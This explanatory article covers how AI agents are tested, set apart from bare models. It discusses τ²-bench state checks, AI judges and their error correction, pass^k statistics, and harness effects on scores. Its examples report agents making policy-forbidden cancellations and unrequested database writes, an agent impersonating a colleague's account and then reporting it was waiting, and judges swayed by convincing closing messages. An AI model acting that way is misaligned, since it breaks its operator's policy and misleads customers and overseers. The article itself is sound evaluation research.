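# Testing AI agents versus testing models in isolation, and whether AI evaluators can judge agents

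## What is tested when an agent is tested

A language model is a neural network, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and returns text. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up a record, changing a booking or running a program. Companies use agents to serve customers by chat and phone, and they need to find out whether an agent does its job before they deploy it. Many established tests date from when models only answered questions, but an agent can also take a wrong action, such as cancelling a flight the customer wanted to keep.

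### From answers to outcomes

The older kind of test is the static benchmark, a fixed list of questions with an answer key. The tester puts each question to the model, compares the reply with the key and reports the share of correct replies. One question in an airline benchmark might be whether an uninsured passenger whose plans have changed may cancel an economy ticket ten days after booking it. If the answer in the key is "no", the model scores a point for replying "no". Its reply doesn't affect the next question or anything outside the test.

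An agent works in a loop. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, sends the model its instructions, a description of each available tool and the conversation so far. The model, which only takes in and produces text, returns either a message for the customer or a tool call, a structured request to run a function such as cancelling a reservation. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop continues until the customer leaves, the model signals that it has finished, or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

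*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines much of the vocabulary for testing such a system. A *task* is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a *trial*. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, including messages, tool calls and tool results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends. A *grader* is any logic that scores some part of the agent's performance, and one task can have several. In the guide's example, a booking agent ends by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

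*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, an introduction to the field from ICLR Blogposts, lists that gap as one of three differences between the two kinds of test. It compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. A static benchmark assesses the output, while an agent test assesses whether the agent reached the goal.

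Agent tests also involve more steps, and a mistake at one step carries into the next. If the agent opens the wrong reservation at the start, everything it does afterwards applies to the wrong trip, however well it reasons. Long tests are also expensive because the harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at each step. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, part of a public library of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect software, warns that its airline test may use about 60 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) with one small model. Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, a single trial per task is weak evidence of consistency, so testers often report pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed.

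The remaining difference is interaction. A static benchmark gives every model the same questions, but in a conversation the next input depends on what the agent has just written, so two agents that start from the same task may face quite different situations five turns later. The test also depends on the quality of whatever plays the other side of the conversation.

Anthropic says explicitly that a test of an agent tests the harness and the model together. If a tester keeps the harness fixed and swaps models, differences in score reflect the models, at least as they perform in that harness. If the tester instead keeps the model fixed and changes the instructions, memory or tools, the differences reflect the harness. A single published score for one model in one harness doesn't show how much each contributed.

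### A cancellation that the agent must refuse

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench illustrates these parts. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched it in June 2024 with two settings, a shop and an airline. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) revised both and added a telephone company. The airline setting has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. It also has six tools that read from the database, six that write to it, a policy in ordinary English and 50 tasks.

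The policy is a few pages long and the harness places it in the agent's instructions. It fixes the current time at 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. Before cancelling anything the agent must obtain the customer's user ID, the reservation ID and the reason. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent has to transfer the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel only if at least one of four conditions holds:

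- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason.

The policy also states that the booking system does not check these conditions, so the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when they are not met. A well-built airline system would probably refuse, but leaving out the check is useful in a test because it leaves the decision entirely to the agent.

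Suppose a customer booked an economy ticket on 5 May without insurance, the airline is running the flight as planned, and the customer now wants to cancel because of a change of plan. None of the four conditions holds, so the agent should refuse. This is a regular type of task. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within such policies, sorts the τ²-bench tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make a correct change.

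A second language model plays the customer, without access to the database or the policy. The instructions printed by Barres and colleagues give the customer's reason for calling, what the customer knows and does not know, and directions for particular turns of the conversation. In one shop task, the simulated customer first asks to drop a single item from an order, asks to cancel the whole order if that is impossible, and gives up on cancelling if the refund cannot go to a gift card. Under general rules, the simulator must paraphrase, release information only as the agent asks for it, never invent facts, and output a stop marker once the goal is met.

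In a good trial of the cancellation task, the agent asks for the two IDs and the reason, reads the reservation, finds that no condition for cancellation applies, and explains that it cannot cancel, leaving the database unchanged.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a τ²-bench trial in which a customer asked for a cancellation that the policy did not allow. The agent read the reservation and cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended smoothly. The benchmark's own scoring failed the trial. An AI judge, a language model that reads the transcript and returns a verdict, passed it. The transcript included the cancellation call, but the judge had not received the policy document. A reader who does not compare the booking date, cabin and insurance with the rules would see nothing wrong in a transcript where a customer asks for something, gets it and says thank you.

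The benchmark's scoring works without reading the conversation for tone or plausibility. Each task comes with a list of correct actions. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models build agents, reuses the airline tasks and describes the procedure: a program takes a fresh copy of the database, replays the correct actions on it, and compares the result with the database that the agent left behind. This is a state check. The program also looks for any facts that the task requires the agent to tell the customer. The reward is the product

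$$r = D \times C,$$

where D is 1 if the two databases match exactly and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the agent communicated every required fact and 0 otherwise. For the forbidden cancellation the list of correct actions contains no write, so the correct final state is simply the starting state. A cancelled reservation makes D zero, and no amount of courtesy in the transcript can restore it.

Im also uses a cruder check that needs only two facts about a trial, whether the task calls for a write and whether the agent made one. The combinations give four labels:

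| | The agent made a write | The agent made no write |
|---|---|---|
| The task calls for a write | correct action | missed action |
| The task calls for no write | premature commitment | correct refusal |

The forbidden cancellation is a premature commitment. The label "correct action" is generous because the check ignores the content of the write. An agent that should have cancelled one reservation but cancelled another would still receive the label. The full state check catches that error.

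*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-235B made at least one write that was not among the correct actions in 54 of 100 airline trials. In 35 of those 54 trials the agent only made extra writes, in 9 it called the right tools with wrong details, and in 10 it did both. The count covers every kind of write, not just forbidden cancellations, and describes one model in one harness. The order of writes can also matter, as one task in the paper shows. The policy bars flight changes on basic economy, the cheapest fare, but allows a change of cabin. The reference solution upgrades the ticket and then changes the flight. Making the same flight change before the upgrade would break the policy.

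### Where the state check falls short

A matching database is good evidence that the agent changed what it should have changed, but much weaker evidence that it behaved well. The airline policy requires the agent to list the details of a booking or a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. An agent that skips this step and guesses right leaves the same database as one that asked. Refusal tasks have a related weakness. An agent that understands nothing and does nothing leaves the database untouched, so it passes unless the task requires it to communicate some fact. A set of tasks therefore needs some that require a change and some that require a refusal. Anthropic advises developers to test both the cases where a behaviour should occur and the cases where it should not.

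The check can also be wrong because the list of correct actions contains errors. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many agents through common tests, describes a cleaned version of the original airline test on its page *Benchmark*. This version keeps only 26 of the 50 tasks. Some tasks were removed because their answer keys cancelled flights that the policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that correctly refused would have failed. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, partly with fixes from outside auditors. Its *τ³-Bench* announces the corrected version, which Barres dates to March 2026.

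The simulated customer also affects an agent's score. Barres and colleagues had two annotators review each of 100 airline conversations and found that the simulated customer made errors in 47. In 13 of those, the errors were serious enough to prevent the agent from completing the task, so even a perfect agent would have scored about 87%.

Their telephone-company setting reduces the problem by giving the simulated customer tools as well. The customer has a mock phone with 15 functions that read its status and 15 that change it, and the agent cannot operate the phone. In one task, the phone shows no service because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The agent has to discover this by asking the customer, then talk the customer through both repairs. A program then checks that the phone's service status is "connected". Barres and colleagues formally model this as a decentralised partially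 observable Markov decision process. The agent and the customer take turns acting on a shared state made up of the agent's database, the customer's phone and the conversation history. Each action is a tool call or a message, and each player observes only part of the state. A reward function assigns the state a value between 0 and 1. The simulator made fewer mistakes in this setting because it reads real values off the phone instead of improvising them. Of 50 conversations, 8 contained a mistake, and 3 of those were critical.

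In the same setting, the researchers compared the ordinary test, in which the agent had to guide a customer, with a version in which the agent controlled the phone itself and had a written summary of the problem. Having to guide the customer lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and by 25 for o4-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025. The model, the phone and the faults were the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates a source of failure that no list of questions would have exposed. Newer models do far better in this setting, and Inspect Evals lists a success rate of 94% for GPT-5.

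### Code, models and people as graders

Anthropic divides graders into code, models and people, and most serious tests of agents mix them. The example of the forbidden cancellation shows how the graders differ in practice.

| Grader | Good at | Bad at | The forbidden cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, such as a state check | Fast, cheap and repeatable verdicts on specific conditions | Valid solutions that its author did not foresee; tone and clarity | Fails it, provided the answer key is right |
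| A model, as AI judge | Open-ended replies and nuance, at large scale | Repeatability; costs more than code and needs calibration against people | May pass it, as in Im's example |
| People | Expert judgement, against which developers calibrate AI judges | Speed, cost and scale | Can catch it if they have the policy and the booking record |

Rigidity is a real drawback of grading agents with code. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a τ²-bench booking task because it found a loophole in the policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had planned. An airline might or might not approve, but the state check fails the agent either way because it compares the final database with a single correct version.

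An AI judge can at least consider an unforeseen solution. A developer usually gives it a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "the agent explained the resolution clearly", and asks for a verdict on each. Some developers also let the judge open files or query the database before deciding, which makes the judge an agent too. Without that access, the judge sees only what the developer gives it, and vague criteria produce inconsistent verdicts. The great practical advantage of an AI judge is that it needs no answer key. As Im points out, a live service usually lacks the correct final state that a benchmark has for every task, so its developers use an AI judge instead.

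Researchers usually check other graders against human judgments, but human graders can disagree with each other. In Im's study, two annotators read the same policy and transcripts, met to align their criteria, and still agreed on policy compliance in only 74% of trials. Some of the disagreement that researchers find between AI judges and human labels must therefore come from inconsistency in the human labels.

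The grader also varies between versions of the same test. In *AppSci-Bench*, an AI judge scores the airline agent's compliance with the policy, but that score doesn't count toward the result. In the Inspect Evals version, a grading model checks whether the agent met goals written in ordinary language, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. The same trial could therefore pass one version and fail the other. Inspect Evals reports 58% for GPT-5 on the airline tasks, against 62.5% on the benchmark's public leaderboard. That gap is smaller than the standard error of about 7 points, and the two runs also differed in the number of trials and the limit on messages, so we can't infer the grader's effect from it. These differences do suggest some caution in comparing airline scores from different sources.

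### When the customer telephones

A voice agent adds speech to the same loop, and engineers build it in one of two ways. The first chains three components. A speech recogniser turns the caller's audio into text, a language model produces a reply or a tool call from that text, and a speech synthesiser turns the reply into audio. Each component leaves a written record that a tester can inspect, but each adds delay, and the language model receives only the recognised words, without the caller's hesitation or tone. The second uses a single speech model that takes in audio and produces audio, calling tools as it goes. It can respond faster and make use of how something was said, and it may also be full-duplex, meaning it can listen while it speaks. However, the tester loses the intermediate text and has to transcribe the call separately, which can introduce errors.

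The state check works for both designs because it is made on the database, not the call. Sierra's *τ-voice* therefore reuses 278 text tasks with identical tools, policies and scoring. Voice adds ways for the agent to write the wrong thing to the database, or nothing at all. Sierra describes callers who fail authentication because the agent misheard one letter of a spelled-out confirmation code, and callers whose "yes" to a cancellation is lost in background noise, so the agent keeps asking. A transcript made from the agent's side of such a call would record what the agent heard, so a grader who relied on it could find the agent's behaviour sensible.

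A company that wants to deploy a chat or telephone agent can rarely test everything the way τ-bench does. It has published scores for the model it plans to use, which other people obtained on static questions or in a different harness, and it has AI systems that can play the customers and grade the conversations at low cost. It therefore needs to know how much it can infer from the model's score about the agent built on that model, and how far it can trust an AI evaluator's judgment of what the agent did.

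## What probability and measurement theory imply

The company can use arithmetic to answer some of its questions before anyone runs an agent. But each result depends on assumptions, and several of them don't hold for agents.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes N steps, every step must be right, and the agent gets each one right with probability p regardless of how the others went. The chance of a flawless trial is then

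$$P(\text{all } N \text{ steps right}) = p^N.$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, errors are independent, and any error fails the task, it will complete about 61% of 50-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. A model that answers 99 of 100 separate questions correctly could therefore fail about two in five 50-step tasks when used as an agent, even with the same accuracy at each step.

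The formula assumes that the steps are independent, that the agent never corrects a mistake, and that it is as accurate in the middle of a trial as it is on separate questions.

The share of flawless trials depends heavily on whether errors at different steps are independent. If each of 50 steps goes wrong in 1% of trials, that share can be anywhere from 50% to 99%. It is 50% if no trial contains more than one error, because the errors are then spread over half the trials. It is 99% if all the errors fall in the same 1% of trials. Real errors tend to cluster, since an agent that has misread the policy will get many steps of the same trial wrong. For a given accuracy per step, clustering leaves more trials flawless, so the simple formula, which assumes independence, is too pessimistic.

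*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long chains of dependent requests to software services. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of the segments when given them one at a time. Multiplying that rate over 20 segments predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-segment chains, but it completed 72.7%. Some of that gap may come from the grading, which checks only the end of the chain and the earlier results that later segments depend on, so an agent can get an intermediate diagnosis wrong and still pass.

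Recovering from errors matters at least as much as avoiding them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a trial is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean trial has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated trial has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and a chance r of recovering. If r is zero, about 10% of trials survive 100 steps. If r is 25%, about 60% do, although the agent makes new errors at the same rate. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a limit of static benchmarks, which can estimate how often a model errs but not how often an agent notices its errors and recovers.

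The assumption that accuracy carries over can also fail in the other direction, when earlier errors make later ones more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who gave models the knowledge and the plan for a task, inserted wrong outputs into the history, and found that later accuracy fell. Wang and colleagues also cite figures for a GPT-4 coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment because edits that have already failed once are more likely to be difficult ones.

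An agent's error can go uncorrected for many turns. In one trial that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An AI annotator examined 95 failed trials of multi-agent systems and found that 72% contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure. In 88% of those, no agent acted on the evidence. Because the sample contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often agents recover. But the findings are consistent with *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which concludes that long tasks fail because agents rarely catch an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often.

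The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent compounding (p^N) a "useful null model" and finds that long trials tend either to go fine or to go badly wrong. It seems right to use p^N as a baseline to compare with measured results, but it is a poor substitute for measuring them.

The same caution applies to a second model that checks the first. An agent and a checker that each get 10% of cases wrong will both be wrong on 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but could both be wrong on as many as 10% if they share a blind spot. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, advise against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence of conditional independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

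### Success once and success every time

Repeated trials of one task raise a similar problem. If an agent has probability ρ of succeeding at a task, and its trials are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-\rho)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \rho^k.$$

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same result every time. For example, if an agent wrongly cancels a customer's reservation, the customer benefits little from the agent's ability to do better on another attempt.

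For a whole benchmark, the tester computes the figure for each task and then averages. The order matters, as two imaginary agents show:

| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in 75% of trials on every task | 75% | over 99.9% | 10% |
| Always solves three quarters of the tasks, never the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An average of 75% is compatible with any pass^8 between these extremes of 10% and 75%, so raising a published average to the eighth power is not a valid way to calculate pass^8. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) makes the general point that the mean does not show how success varies from task to task.

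If eight customers call with randomly chosen requests, either agent has about a 10% chance of getting all eight right, so it is easy to read too much into pass^8. The agents differ in whether the request predicts the failure. The second agent always fails on certain kinds of request, so the company can find those and send them to a person. It can't do this with the first agent, which fails a quarter of the time on every kind of request.

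Estimating pass^k takes some care too. If an agent succeeds in C of N trials of a task, the unbiased estimate is the share of all groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded:

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{C}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in three of four trials, three of the six possible pairs of trials contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate gives 56%. Squaring overestimates pass^2 on average because it can count the same success twice. The unbiased formula requires at least k trials of each task, so four trials per task give no unbiased estimate of pass^8.

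One of the two measures can improve while the other barely changes. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on about 500 tasks from five business settings. Average success rose in every setting. The estimates of pass^k also rose, but pass@20 hardly changed. Training had mostly made the model more consistent at tasks it could already solve sometimes.

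Extra trials don't replace extra tasks. If M tasks are a random sample of the work the agent will face, and the tester runs each N times, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right),$$

where τ² is the variance of the true success rate between tasks. On 50 tasks with one trial each, both imaginary agents have a standard error of 6.1 percentage points. Four trials per task halve it for the first agent. For the second they change nothing, because each task gives the same result every time and the only uncertainty is about tasks outside the sample. Benchmark authors also usually choose their tasks deliberately, and no number of trials corrects an unrepresentative choice.

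### Who decides that a trial succeeded

All these formulas require knowing which trials succeeded. Software engineers call the mechanism that decides this a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. For ordinary software, a tester can often write down the expected output for a fixed input. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains that this works badly for agents because the same request can have several acceptable answers, and which ones are acceptable may depend on the context and the user.

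In a benchmark such as τ²-bench, the scoring program is the oracle. The scoring program can also have faults, so *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tests it instead of the agent. For example, a fault in replaying the correct actions can change the verdict on a good trial. The check for required facts looks for exact strings, so, unlike the database comparison, it depends on the language of the reply.

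In a live service, the AI judge takes over as the oracle. Whatever the judge's abilities, its input limits what it can decide.

Suppose an agent calls the cancellation tool, receives an ambiguous error message, and tells the customer that the booking is cancelled. In one trial the cancellation went through before the error, and in another it did not. The transcripts are identical, so a judge that reads only the transcript passes both with the same probability, a. It falsely passes the failed trial with probability a and falsely fails the successful one with probability 1 − a, so the two error rates always add up to 1. A judge that always gives the same verdict on the same transcript must be wrong about exactly one of the trials, and a judge that never passes the failed trial can never pass the successful one either. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) proves this for any evaluator, including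 one that decides partly at random. The judge can decline to answer, but it must do so equally often in both cases.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) deliberately builds such pairs to test agents. Both versions have the same request and history, ending in an ambiguous reply, but the operation has taken effect in only one. An agent that retries without checking duplicates the operation in that version, and an agent that finishes without checking leaves it undone in the other. Checking the current state first works in both. A judge that can query the database can do the same.

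*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) generalises the argument. An evaluator's observations sort all possible situations into groups, and it can't tell apart the situations within a group. Further evidence helps only if it splits a group, so asking the agent whether the cancellation worked doesn't help if the agent saw only the same error message. The agent's closing summary is weak evidence because the agent controls what it contains. Looking up the reservation again is better evidence because it can show whether the cancellation worked and the agent doesn't write the result.

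The argument applies only when observations are identical. In τ²-bench the transcript normally includes every tool call and its result, which is enough to reconstruct what happened to the database. The forbidden cancellation that Im's judge passed was visible in the transcript, so unseen state can't explain that mistake. However, Im's main experiment shortened each tool result to 600 characters and cut the middle out of long transcripts, which can make different trials look the same. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a supervisor who reads only a model's text and must tell knowledge from plausible invention. Its conclusion depends on whether the two kinds of text look alike, which has to be tested by experiment.

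### Consistent verdicts and correct verdicts

A judge can have all the relevant information and still measure the wrong thing. Measurement theory distinguishes reliability, whether a measure gives the same result twice under the same conditions, from validity, whether it measures what it is meant to. A judge that passes every trial is perfectly reliable, but it is useless because its verdicts don't distinguish success from failure.

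Reliability limits validity. If a judge reads the same trials twice and contradicts itself on some share of them, its error rate must be at least half that share, because one of the two verdicts on each such trial is wrong. Im's judge agreed with itself on 98.2% of trials, which implies an error rate of at least 0.9%. The error rate could still be far higher, and the judge agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of trials. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the same judge reduces random error but not consistent bias.

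Validity also depends on what the tester wants to know. Im separates three questions: whether the agent handled the task, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that in the airline tasks, 8 to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct. A judge that disagrees with the state check is therefore not always wrong.

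### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the overall pass rate even though some individual verdicts remain wrong. Rogan and Gladen published the method for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

Let θ be the true pass rate. The judge's sensitivity, q₁, is the share of successful trials that it passes, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of failed trials that it fails. The pass rate that the judge reports, p, combines correct passes and false passes:

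$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Solving for θ gives

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

If 600 of 1,000 trials succeeded, a judge with sensitivity 0.95 and specificity 0.70 passes 570 of the successes and 120 of the 400 failures, so it reports a 69% success rate. The formula corrects this to (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 60%.

With these error rates, the judge overstates true pass rates below about 86% and understates those above it. It also shrinks differences in pass rate, so a real improvement of 10 points appears as 6.5 points.

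The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates successes from failures. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes both equally often. Because the formula divides by J, it also magnifies sampling error. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right],$$

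where n is the number of trials that only the judge has graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of failed and successful trials that people have labelled to estimate the judge's error rates. With n = 500 and 100 labelled trials of each kind, the standard error in the example is 4.7 points. If specificity drops to 0.25, J falls from 0.65 to 0.20 and the standard error rises to about 13 points, which makes the estimate nearly worthless.

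Judging more trials helps only up to a point, because the judge's own error rates remain uncertain. In the original example, even an unlimited number of judged trials leaves a standard error of about 3.5 points. Labelling 200 random trials by hand, without the judge, gives the same precision. Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge gives a more precise estimate than hand labelling alone. Under their condition, a judge that recognises successes and failures equally well must be right at least 85% of the time, and more if the true pass rate is far from one half. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot replies met this condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

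A judge is more economical if the company can label trials once and reuse the measured error rates for every later version of its agent. The formula allows the true pass rate to change between versions, but it requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to stay the same.

Suppose a second agent succeeds less often but writes more convincing closing messages, so the judge passes half of its failures instead of 30%:

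| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 60% | 55% |
| Judge's specificity (sensitivity is 0.95 for both) | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Pass rate the judge reports | 69% | 75% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 69% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 60% | 55% |

The judge ranks the worse agent first, and correcting with the wrong error rates widens the false lead from 6 points to 9. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same pattern in real data, using two small models' answers to biology questions. The better model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting those verdicts with the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. J was only 0.09 for the better model's answers, against 0.38 for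 the other's. The questions were static, but the mechanism does not depend on that.

Fiedler's preferred alternative, PPI++, starts from the agent's human-labelled pass rate and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on all trials and on the labelled ones. If the judge is poor, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the human-labelled pass rate. In the biology example, PPI++ put the right model ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap. Lee and colleagues object that such methods become biased when the labelled trials have a different true pass rate from the rest. A company can avoid that by labelling a random sample of each agent's own trials, but this requires new labels for every agent. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J for each system compared, with confidence intervals, and making weaker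 claims when J is low or differs between systems.

Correcting the average pass rate for the judge's errors does not correct pass^k. The agent that always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest has a true pass^8 of 75%. If the judge from the first example errs independently on each trial, it passes all eight trials of a solved task only 66% of the time and almost never passes all eight of an unsolved one, so the measured pass^8 is about 50%. If it instead makes the same mistake every time it sees a given task, the measured pass^8 is 79%. The judge's average pass rate is 79% in both cases, so a tester would need repeated verdicts on each task, checked against human labels, to tell which applies.

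## Experiments that keep the model and change its harness or repeat its runs

A company that sees a model's published score wants to know how close the model will come to it in the company's own harness. Researchers can test this by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it. They can also rerun the same task without changing anything. Several large experiments of both kinds appeared in 2026. Their results agree that the harness affects the score, but estimates of the effect range from a few points to more than 70, partly because the studies compared different things.

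### The same model in a different harness

In SWE-bench and its variants, an agent receives a code repository and a description of a bug, and passes if its changes make a set of failing tests pass. On one variant, SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in SEAL, a standard harness for comparing models, and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, take these figures from a leaderboard kept by the vendor Morph. The 9.5-point gain from changing the harness is about twice the 4.9-point gap between the first- and sixth-ranked models in SEAL.

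They also cite wider gaps from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of tasks in a harness designed for coding and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. The sample is small, but both gaps are at least 3.5 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck. However, the harnesses are finished products that differ in many ways, and these comparisons don't show which difference mattered.

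For a cleaner test, the researchers built three harnesses themselves. The minimal one has no retries after a failed tool call, no compression of long histories and no checks on the model's output. The improved one adds retries and compression. The full one also makes the model check itself at every step, watches for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Three models attempted the same 100 coding tasks twice in each harness, with these success rates:

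| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Each model scored between 8.5 and 13 points higher with the full harness than with the minimal one, while switching models within a harness changed the score by at most 5 points. The average variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the average variance between models.

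The 7.8 ratio shouldn't be quoted as a fact about agents in general, because it depends on the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models that sat close together on a coding leaderboard and three harnesses that ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate. Testing one weak model and two strong ones with three similar harnesses could reverse the ratio. The researchers don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable ability. They also count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which is one trial in 200. The gain from the full harness is better supported, because all three models show it.

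### Many models crossed with many harnesses

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used harnesses that people actually install. It ran ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data and reporting on it. A program scores the work without an AI judge. It inspects the files the agent leaves behind and awards partial credit for each completed part of the job, but a prohibited action, such as tampering with a protected file, reduces the whole score to zero.

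For nine of the ten models, the mean scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in one harness and 25.9 in another. No harness was best for every model. Excluding one harness, Nanobot, shrinks the gap to 4 points or less for five of those nine models.

The gaps are wider on the stricter measure, the share of tasks on which the agent earned full credit. That share differed by 13.5 points between the best and worst harnesses for GLM-5.3, and by 9.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest mean score. But each combination of model and harness attempted each task only once, so luck alone would produce some gap. If all seven harnesses were equally good and every task had a 26% chance of full credit (the overall rate), the best and worst would still differ by about 7 points on average. The gap expected from luck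 is smaller than that because some tasks are easier than others and all the harnesses attempted the same ones. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the 13.5-point gap, but it could account for much of the 9.1-point gap.

Choosing harnesses on one set of tasks and testing the choice on another gives a more trustworthy figure. Yao and colleagues found that picking the best harness for each model, instead of one harness for all of them, raised the full-credit rate on new tasks by 2.5 to 2.7 points but changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points in either direction. Matching the harness to the model helps, but by much less than the largest gaps suggest.

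Running each combination only once also makes individual cases hard to interpret. In one task, a participant had sent a revised CV, and a declaration attached earlier was still valid. GPT-5.6 Luna in the Hermes harness downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant a needless reminder. It later checked the files it had saved, which didn't include the declaration, and found no fault. The same model in the Goose harness kept both documents. The harness may have caused the difference, but the model might equally have behaved differently on a second run in Hermes.

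Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, published in October, ran every task four times. They crossed four harnesses with four models on four benchmarks, and with three of the models on two more. The gap between a model's best and worst harness depended heavily on the kind of work:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Smallest gap for any model | Largest gap for any model |
|---|---|---|---|
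| VitaBench | Service requests over several turns | 4 points (Kimi K2.7) | 11 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Work at a command line | 3 points (Qwen3.6) | 18 points (MiniMax M3) |
| SWE-bench-45 | Repairing code | 5 points (DeepSeek V4 Flash) | 38 points (Kimi K2.7) |
| LOCA-Bench | Planning with very long inputs | 28 points (Qwen3.6) | 74 points (MiniMax M3) |

VitaBench is the closest of these to customer service, and it shows the smallest differences between harnesses. On LOCA-Bench, where most of the difficulty is managing a long history, Codex CLI was the best harness for all four models. On the code repairs, which model scored higher depended on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 36% and MiniMax M3 scored 31% in Codex CLI, but in OpenCode they scored 32% and 63%.

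To work out whether the model or the harness is at fault, the researchers also recorded whether each trial ended normally and left output the grader could read, even if it was wrong. A timeout suggests a problem with the interface or with error recovery. A wrong result from a trial that ended normally is a reason to check the agent's planning, or whether it followed its plan.

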